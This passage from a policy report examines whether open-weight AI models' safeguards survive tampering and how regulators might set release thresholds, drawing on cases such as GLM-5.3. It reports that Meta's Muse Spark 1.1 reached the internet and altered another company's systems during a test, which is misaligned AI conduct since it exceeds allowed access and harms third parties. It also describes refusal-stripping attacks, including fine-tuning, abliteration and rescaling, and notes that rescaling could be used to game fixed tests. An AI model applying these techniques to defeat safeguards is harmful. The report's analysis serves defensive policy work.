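On the training questions, rescaling removed all of the filter's advantage. On the held-back questions, which better measure what the model can do, it closed about 9 points of a 15-point gap. Rosati and colleagues say filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once testers account for rescaling, but the held-back results don't support a claim that strong. Elsewhere they describe their finding more cautiously, as a limit on certification rather than on the usefulness of filtering. Their attack also ran for far fewer than the 10,000 steps in the original study. Their mathematical account of rescaling covers plain gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm,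 and they note that other algorithms need their own analysis.

The last row of the table should worry a regulator more. The unfiltered model looked more durable than the filtered one after a change that removed no knowledge. A developer could use the same change to pass a fixed fine-tuning test, and an attacker could reverse it with almost no effort.

### Rules for a valid test

A failed attack is evidence that a safeguard works only if the same attack succeeds on the model without the safeguard, so testers have to show that first. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which tests a defence that deceives people who strip out a model's refusals, did this for Qwen3.5 models with 9, 27 and 122 billion parameters. It required the attack to get enough accurate harmful content out of the undefended version of a model before it evaluated the defence on that model. It also registered its rules before taking the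 measurements and dated any later changes. Attacking the undefended model on the same budget also shows how much the safeguard adds to the cost of an attack.

Testers then need several kinds of attack. The results above suggest a minimum set:

- full fine-tuning and add-on methods such as LoRA, since TAR resisted most of the first and failed against the second;
- edits that need no training, such as abliteration;
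- documents or a search tool that supply the missing information;
- rescaling and other changes that leave the model's answers the same;
- combinations of these, such as fine-tuning followed by documents.

As in the worst-case evaluation, the highest score counts. Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet knows which attacks are necessary and which are redundant, so the list of attacks will have to change.

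The settings matter as much as the kind of attack. Hossain and colleagues' 40 trials per attack are a reasonable but not generous starting point. If one combination in fifty breaks a safeguard, as in the earlier example, 40 random trials would find one only 55 percent of the time. Software that uses earlier trials to choose the next one should do better.

Someone other than the developer should choose and run the attacks. Developers will naturally test the attacks they had in mind when they built the defence, and Casper and colleagues' comparison suggests that outsiders break through much sooner. The outsiders need the weights, along with the knowledge of the safeguard and the reward for breaking it discussed earlier.

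Testers need to repeat each attack because the results can vary between runs. The rescaled filtered model above averaged 54.0 percent on held-back questions, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points over three runs. If the limit were 55 percent, the average would pass, but about 42 percent of runs would fail, assuming scores follow a normal distribution. An attacker who made three attempts would have about an 80 percent chance of getting at least one model above the limit. Testers should therefore judge the safeguard by its highest-scoring run, and test that model again on new questions in case the score was due to chance.

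The failure score must be set before the test starts, along with a limit on how much general ability the altered model may lose. The score should count correct answers, so that a safeguard gets credit for making a stripped model give false instructions. Testers should also report how the safeguard affects the model before any attack. Otherwise, a developer could pass by releasing a model that is bad at everything.

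Testing costs more than a single attacker would spend, because testers don't know which method will work and must try several. At the lowest tier, giving each of nine kinds of attack the full $1,000 budget and running everything three times would cost $27,000. A large developer could easily afford that, but a university might need public funding.

### Which budgets are within reach

The table compares the evidence with the lowest of the illustrative budgets, $1,000 of computing and any published tool.

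| Safeguard | Best reported result | What other tests found | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | No claim of durability | Falls to free tools or 64 harmful examples | Fails |
| TAR | Resists most of 28 attacks, up to 5,000 steps | Large loss of general ability; still reaches a high harmfulness score | Fails |
| SEAM | Harmful fine-tuning damages the model | Abliteration raises compliance to between 73 and 96 percent | Fails |
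| Booster | Resists 64 steps with 2 percent harmful data | No real protection against full-strength fine-tuning | Fails |
| Data filtering, biology | Resists 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | Rescaling closes part of the gap; supplied documents get round it | Unproven, and fails if attackers can use documents |

Safeguards added after training fall far short of withstanding a $1,000 attack. Outside testers have confirmed that they last through roughly 500 steps of fine-tuning. At 30,000 tokens a step, the average in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, 500 steps on a model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost about $1.30. A hundredfold improvement in durability would raise that to about $130.

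Filtering has a better chance of surviving. At the prices used earlier, the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues cost $26, while the lowest tier's budget is $1,000. An attacker who spent that whole budget on one run could use about 11.5 billion tokens. It isn't clear how much the extra tokens would help, since the attacker would have to find far more relevant text or repeat the same text. Running this longer attack on the published models could settle the question cheaply.

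If a regulator applied the lowest tier's 45 percent limit to the biology benchmark, the filtered model would have failed after only 293 fine-tuning updates, narrowly as released and clearly after rescaling. The limit is illustrative, though, and fine-tuning on benchmark questions may teach a model the format as well as the subject.

Whether a safeguard survives also depends on whether attackers in the test can use documents. The lowest tier allows any published tool, which would include a search engine, and no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested would pass if attackers could use one. A regulator could reasonably exclude tasks whose answers appear in a document, because the attacker would already have those answers. The test would then focus on planning, troubleshooting and combining sources, where a model's own knowledge should matter most. Nobody has published a tampering test of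 a filtered model on tasks like these.

All of this evidence for filtering comes from biology. For cyberattack, the overlap with ordinary programming gives even less reason to expect a pass.

The higher tiers are out of reach for now. The longest *Deep Ignorance* attack used about 0.1 percent of the middle tier's $25,000 computing budget. The top tier allows twenty times that budget, along with experts who can write new training material.

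## Deciding releases below, near and above the threshold

Before deciding whether to publish a model's weights, a developer should have a worst-case score for each hazard domain and a tampering test result for any domain where that score crosses a threshold. In the illustrative tiers, the tamper-resistance requirement starts at a score of 45 and gets stricter at 55 and 65. Release decisions are easy for models that score far below 45 and hard for models that score above it and have no lasting safeguard.

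### Below the threshold

An attacker who strips the safeguards from a model below the threshold gains little dangerous capability, so the developer doesn't need to prove that the safeguards resist tampering. Three less burdensome duties are still worth keeping.

The most important step is to test the model once with its safeguards removed, because otherwise nobody knows that it is below the threshold. Free tools strip refusals in minutes, so most of the work is writing and running the hazard questions, and a regulator could supply the questions. The simple first pass suggested earlier, with refusals removed and a search tool added, is enough unless the total with margins is near 45.

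The developer should also publish a model card with the results, the version it tested and the date. Ordinary fine-tuning can erase refusals by accident, so the developer should use the card to tell companies to test again after customising the model.

The last duty is to give researchers a contact for reporting flaws. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains that a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who install it, while the flaw spreads to every product built on the model. The developer also needs a way to warn the people affected.

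A licence that forbids misuse is no substitute for any of these. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

### Light-touch proposals

The American government has gone further towards leaving open models alone. In August 2026 the White House finished its voluntary review process for advanced models but decided not to publish it. According to a leaked detail reported in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the process excludes open-weight models.

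Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* defends the exemption, arguing that officials should look for dangerous capabilities without making every downloadable model wait for federal review. Tech Policy Press objects that open and closed models can misbehave in the same ways. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and the article argues that there is no reason to test that version less strictly.

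A capability threshold would meet both concerns, since it would let weak models be released without waiting for testing while still requiring it for strong ones. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, had earlier recommended that the government set criteria for which models need testing before their developers release the weights. Exempting all open-weight models would remove this check from releases that can't be reversed.

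American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft of their models and distillation by Chinese rivals. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any laboratory claiming this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations.

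The schedule addresses a commercial problem. American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so customers can't plan around them, and many build on Chinese models instead. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open-weight models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones.

The plan suits models below the threshold, where regular releases bring most of the benefits of openness at little risk. It is harder to apply near the threshold. The institute wants models that are strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property, and it concedes that the range of models that meet all three conditions may be narrow. The best Chinese models are now good at hacking, which makes that range narrower. A laboratory that lost its legal protection whenever a model failed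 the evaluation would also have a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. The plan would work better if a failed evaluation suspended the release schedule without penalty.

### Crossing the line after release

A model that was below the threshold at release can cross it later. Someone can train it further or merge it with a stronger model. New software can let it use tools better or work on a task for longer. The regulator can also lower the threshold, because new evidence shows that less capability is enough to cause harm or because defences have weakened.

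Further training can greatly improve a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a permissive licence and released its successor, GLM-5.3, in August. According to the newer model's card, *GLM-5.3*, the two share a base model and every gain came from post-training. On ExploitGym, which has 869 tasks in building attacks, the number solved within two hours rose from 29 to 105. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit real software flaws, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent.

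Anyone with the GLM-5.2 weights could have tried the same thing, but few could have afforded it. Z.ai trained the model in so many simulated workspaces that it used AI agents to help build them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The example is therefore better evidence of what a well-funded laboratory can add to a public model than of what a lone attacker can.

If a model crosses the threshold after release, nobody can recall it. Developers can mark a model's weights or its output so that investigators can trace altered copies, but a determined person can remove the marks. Software companies can also respond by patching flaws sooner, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen customers more strictly.

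Re-testing is still useful because it warns defenders and affects what the developer may publish next. The framework's call for new tests after any material change would have covered GLM-5.3, which differed from its predecessor only in post-training. A regulator could also re-test the most widely downloaded models already in circulation whenever it lowered the threshold, or whenever a new attack method raised the scores of similar models by more than the allowance for later progress.

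### When small increases add up

Each release can look harmless compared with the one before it. Suppose a regulator lets developers publish any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best open model, which currently scores 43. If each new best model uses the full 3 points, the eighth will score 67 and will have passed all three lines, although no developer added more than 3 points. If a new best model came out every six weeks, this would take less than a year.

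One remedy is for the regulator to compare every release with the best open model from a fixed date, such as January 2026, and allow a total increase of 10 points. In the example, the third release would score 52 and fit within the allowance, but the fourth would score 55 and exceed it. The fourth developer could fairly complain that its rivals had used up the allowance, and developers would have a reason to race. A fixed line avoids both problems by giving every developer the same limit.

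Risk can also accumulate while scores stay flat, if later models are small enough for more people to run. The framework recommends periodically reviewing whether the trend across releases calls for a different threshold. That review should consider how many people can run models at each capability level, as well as the best model's score.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

European rules treat a company that significantly changes a model as its new provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a change usually counts as significant if it takes more than a third of the computation the original developer used for training.

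For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $26 million at the prices used earlier. A company that spent $1 million on fine-tuning the model would normally not become its provider. A fine-tuning attack of 300 million tokens on the same model would cost about $1,500, about 1/17,000 of the cut-off.

In April, Gomes (2026) objected in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that removing safeguards takes negligible computation, so the rule misses the modifications that matter most. The objection is correct, but lowering the cut-off wouldn't solve the problem, because a cut-off low enough to catch the removal of refusals would also make a hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters a provider.

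The cut-off may also miss much larger changes. The post-training of DeepSeek's R1 took about a quarter as much computation as the training before it, so a different company could have done it and stayed below the one-third cut-off. A threshold rule could instead apply the same capability trigger to modifiers as to original developers. Anyone who published an altered model with a hazard score above the line would then take on the duty. This would at least reach companies that publish under their own names.

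Gomes would rather control the hardware, for example with chips that record large training runs and limit unverified ones. But an attack that needs one chip for less than a day looks like any other small job. The best point to intervene against this kind of tampering is still the original developer's choice before release.

### Near the threshold

A model is near the threshold when its measured score is below it but the score plus its margins reaches or exceeds it. The tamper-resistance requirement then applies, because the burden of proof is on the developer. The developer can still reduce the uncertainty with more test tasks, a second team of testers or a longer period before publication.

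Waiting is often worth the cost because the developer can still publish later. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is above the threshold and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that another month of testing would reveal this. The month then has a 10 percent chance of preventing a dangerous release. If it costs the developer $2 million in lost business, the delay is worthwhile when such a release would cause more than $20 million of harm on average. For a cyberattack costing $500 million, this means the release would have to raise the chance of an attack by more than 4 percentage points.

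Staged release lets a developer learn about a model before publishing its weights. According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines, which tested its Inkling models before publishing them, proposes starting with a monitored API and widening access towards full weights only when the evidence supports it. Intermediate steps in its framework include access for vetted researchers and downloads for approved users.

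These stages provide different evidence. A hosted service shows how people try to misuse a model and which prompts get past its refusals, but not what happens when somebody changes the weights. Letting approved users download the model also carries some of the risk of full release, since one leaked copy could make the weights public. The developer should decide before each stage which result would stop the next one, because otherwise the stages only postpone publication.

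### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the best-documented case of a developer delaying open weights because of a measured danger.

1. **14 August 2026.** Z.ai announced the model and said that it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. It reported 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, where Anthropic's best model scored 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed Anthropic's model by 54.4 to 78.0 percent. Nobody had verified the figures, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.
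2. **The next two weeks.** Selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, and Z.ai planned to widen access afterwards. It said it would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. It also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.
3. **27 August.** The weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, became available.
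4. **28 August.** Z.ai published the weights of the full model, which has 753 billion parameters.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told The Standard that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. The company said that cyber ability had grown faster than it expected during post-training.

The delay did little to solve the tampering problem. Of the three protections, only the refusal training came with the download. The limit on sensitive functions no longer applied, because the published weights contained those functions. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

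The licence includes an unusual requirement that any company that rents out access to models and has annual revenue above $10 billion, counting its affiliates, pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. This covers the largest cloud providers but not smaller hosts or individuals.

Cornelißen also points out that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. The model card reports many capability scores but no results from the safety review. Without a stated pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether any finding could have stopped the release.

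A month later, Anthropic tested the published model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release in April, succeeded in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did, but after Anthropic removed its safeguards, it refused only 6 percent of them.

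Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, estimates that removing the safeguards costs about $1,200, slightly more than the lowest illustrative budget and about a fortieth of the middle one. Anthropic sells a competing product and campaigns for regulation, so its report deserves some caution. But Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI also found GLM-5.3 able to automate exploits at a similar level to Mythos.

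Under a threshold rule, GLM-5.3 would probably have counted as above the threshold for cyberattack capability. Two weeks is a reasonable time to confirm that, but too short to build a durable safeguard, even if Z.ai had known how.

### Above the threshold without a durable safeguard

No published safeguard has been shown to withstand even the lowest attack budget, so most developers whose models are above the threshold will have to remove the dangerous capability, delay the release, host the model themselves, or argue that releasing it adds little risk.

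Removing the dangerous ability is the only option that reduces the danger and still lets the developer release a model. It may take fairly little work when the ability came from post-training, as with GLM-5.3, because the developer can return to the base model and repeat the later training without the security exercises. But defenders also lose the use of that ability, and nobody has published a test showing that cyberattack ability stays removed after tampering.

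Delaying a release gives defenders time to prepare. In July, AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The Decoder reports that AISI regards this gap as a window in which defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can act first. Publishing a model immediately shortens that window for everyone.

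The benefit of one developer's delay fades quickly. Suppose three rivals each have a 10 percent chance per month of publishing an equally capable model. The chance that none has done so is 73 percent after one month and 15 percent after six. Delay also helps only if defenders use the time, so a developer should say who will do what during the delay. Delay is most justified when defenders have a specific task with a deadline, such as patching the flaws that the model has already found.

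Hosting the model lets the developer keep its external controls and most of the commercial value. It disadvantages people who can't send their data to someone else, and defenders whose legitimate work looks like an attack, as Hugging Face's did in July. Cornelißen describes another case, in which a commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in an open-source maintainer's own software. Gomes adds that restricting access without a supervised alternative pushes users towards informal channels and foreign providers. Microsoft warns in its letter that attackers can breach closed systems too. Verified access for security teams addresses some of these problems, but doesn't help people who can't share their data.

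Cornelißen makes a version of the marginal-risk argument for GLM-5.3, noting that even the most compressed copy takes up 217 gigabytes and that anyone who can afford the hardware to run it could have bought access to a commercial model for $20. This is a fair point about cost, but the commercial provider can monitor a $20 account and close it.

Comparison with other open models would not have justified releasing GLM-5.3 either. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent. Independent testers had found Kimi K3 unable to run arbitrary code in any of the benchmark's 41 tasks. After GLM-5.3 came out, the next developer could much more easily justify a release by comparing its model with existing open models.

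Hosting seems the best default because it is the only one of the four options that a developer can fully reverse. Removing the dangerous capability is better when a tampering test shows that the removal worked. A marginal-risk argument should require strong evidence, including an outside test of both models under the same conditions and a comparison of who can run them.

### Three models through the procedure

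The following models and figures are invented. The regulator requires hazard tests for any open-weight model that took more than 10^24 operations to train or learned from a model that did. Each test has 400 tasks. The regulator adds to each score the upper half of its 95 percent confidence interval and 8 points for later progress, then compares the total with the tiers. It applies the same margins to scores after tampering.

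| | Small general model | Near-frontier model | Frontier coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 9.6 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Trigger for testing | Learned from a larger model | Compute | Compute |
| Worst-case biology score (with margins) | 29 (41) | 44 (57, then 54) | 30 (42) |
| Worst-case cyber score (with margins) | 14 (25) | 30 (42) | 72 (84) |
| Tier | None | Tier 1, biology | Tier 3, cyber |
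| Attack budget | None | $1,000 | $1,000, $50,000 and $1 million |
| Score after a $1,000 attack, with margins | Not needed | 44, limit 45 | 68, limit 45 |
| Decision | Publish | Publish in stages | Host only |

A university trained a small general-purpose model, with 8 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about a tenth of the screening line, but it must be tested because some of those tokens were answers written by a much larger model. The university removes the model's refusals with a free tool, adds a search engine and runs the regulator's questions. The higher total is 41, in biology. Because this is below 45, the university publishes the weights with a model card and a contact address, and doesn't have to make the safeguards tamper-resistant.

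The near-frontier model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. Its developer knew before training that the model would face hazard tests, so it filtered the biology data at the start. In the worst-case evaluation, the model scores 44 in biology. The margins raise this to 57, which is in Tier 2, so the developer would have to show that the filter withstands a $50,000 attack.

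The developer instead pays for a larger test with 1,600 tasks. The score stays at 44, but the narrower confidence interval lowers the total to 54, which is in Tier 1. The safeguard now has to withstand a budget of $1,000 instead of $50,000.

Outside testers then spend $1,000 on each of several attacks, and repeat each one. The best attack scores 34, or 44 with margins added, so the model passes by less than a point. If the attack had scored 36, the total would have been above 46 and the model would have failed. Because the result is so close to the limit, the developer first offers the model through its own service for six weeks and gives the weights to two more teams. It commits to not publishing the weights if either team gets a total of 45 or more. Both teams get lower totals, so the developer publishes the weights.

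This outcome is optimistic, and it depends on the regulator leaving out questions that an attacker could answer by supplying a document.

A large company trained the **frontier coding model** heavily on programming and security tasks. With the margins, its cyber score of 84 puts it in Tier 3. Its biology score is below the line, so the duty covers only cyberattack. The safeguard is refusal training, and testers raise the total to 68 for less than $1,000. Because the model has failed the cheapest test, testers don't need to run the most expensive one, which costs $1 million.

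The company tries to remove the ability by repeating the post-training without security exercises. The model's score on an ordinary programming test drops from 74 to 69. After a $1,000 attack, the new version's cyber total is 54, down from 68 but still above the limit of 45.

The company next points out that an open model with a total of 60 is already available. The regulator rejects the comparison because that model is also above the threshold. The company then asks to publish after three months, but it can't name any defensive work that would be finished by then.

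The company therefore keeps the model on its own servers and gives verified security teams access. It would also like to publish a smaller version, which has to go through the same tests because smaller models can also be dangerous. Anthropic found, for example, that GLM-5.3-Flash could build multi-step attacks on known flaws for about $20 of usage. The regulator schedules a review of the main model in six months. By then the company must repeat the tampering test with any new methods and report how many of the flaws found by the hosted model have patches.
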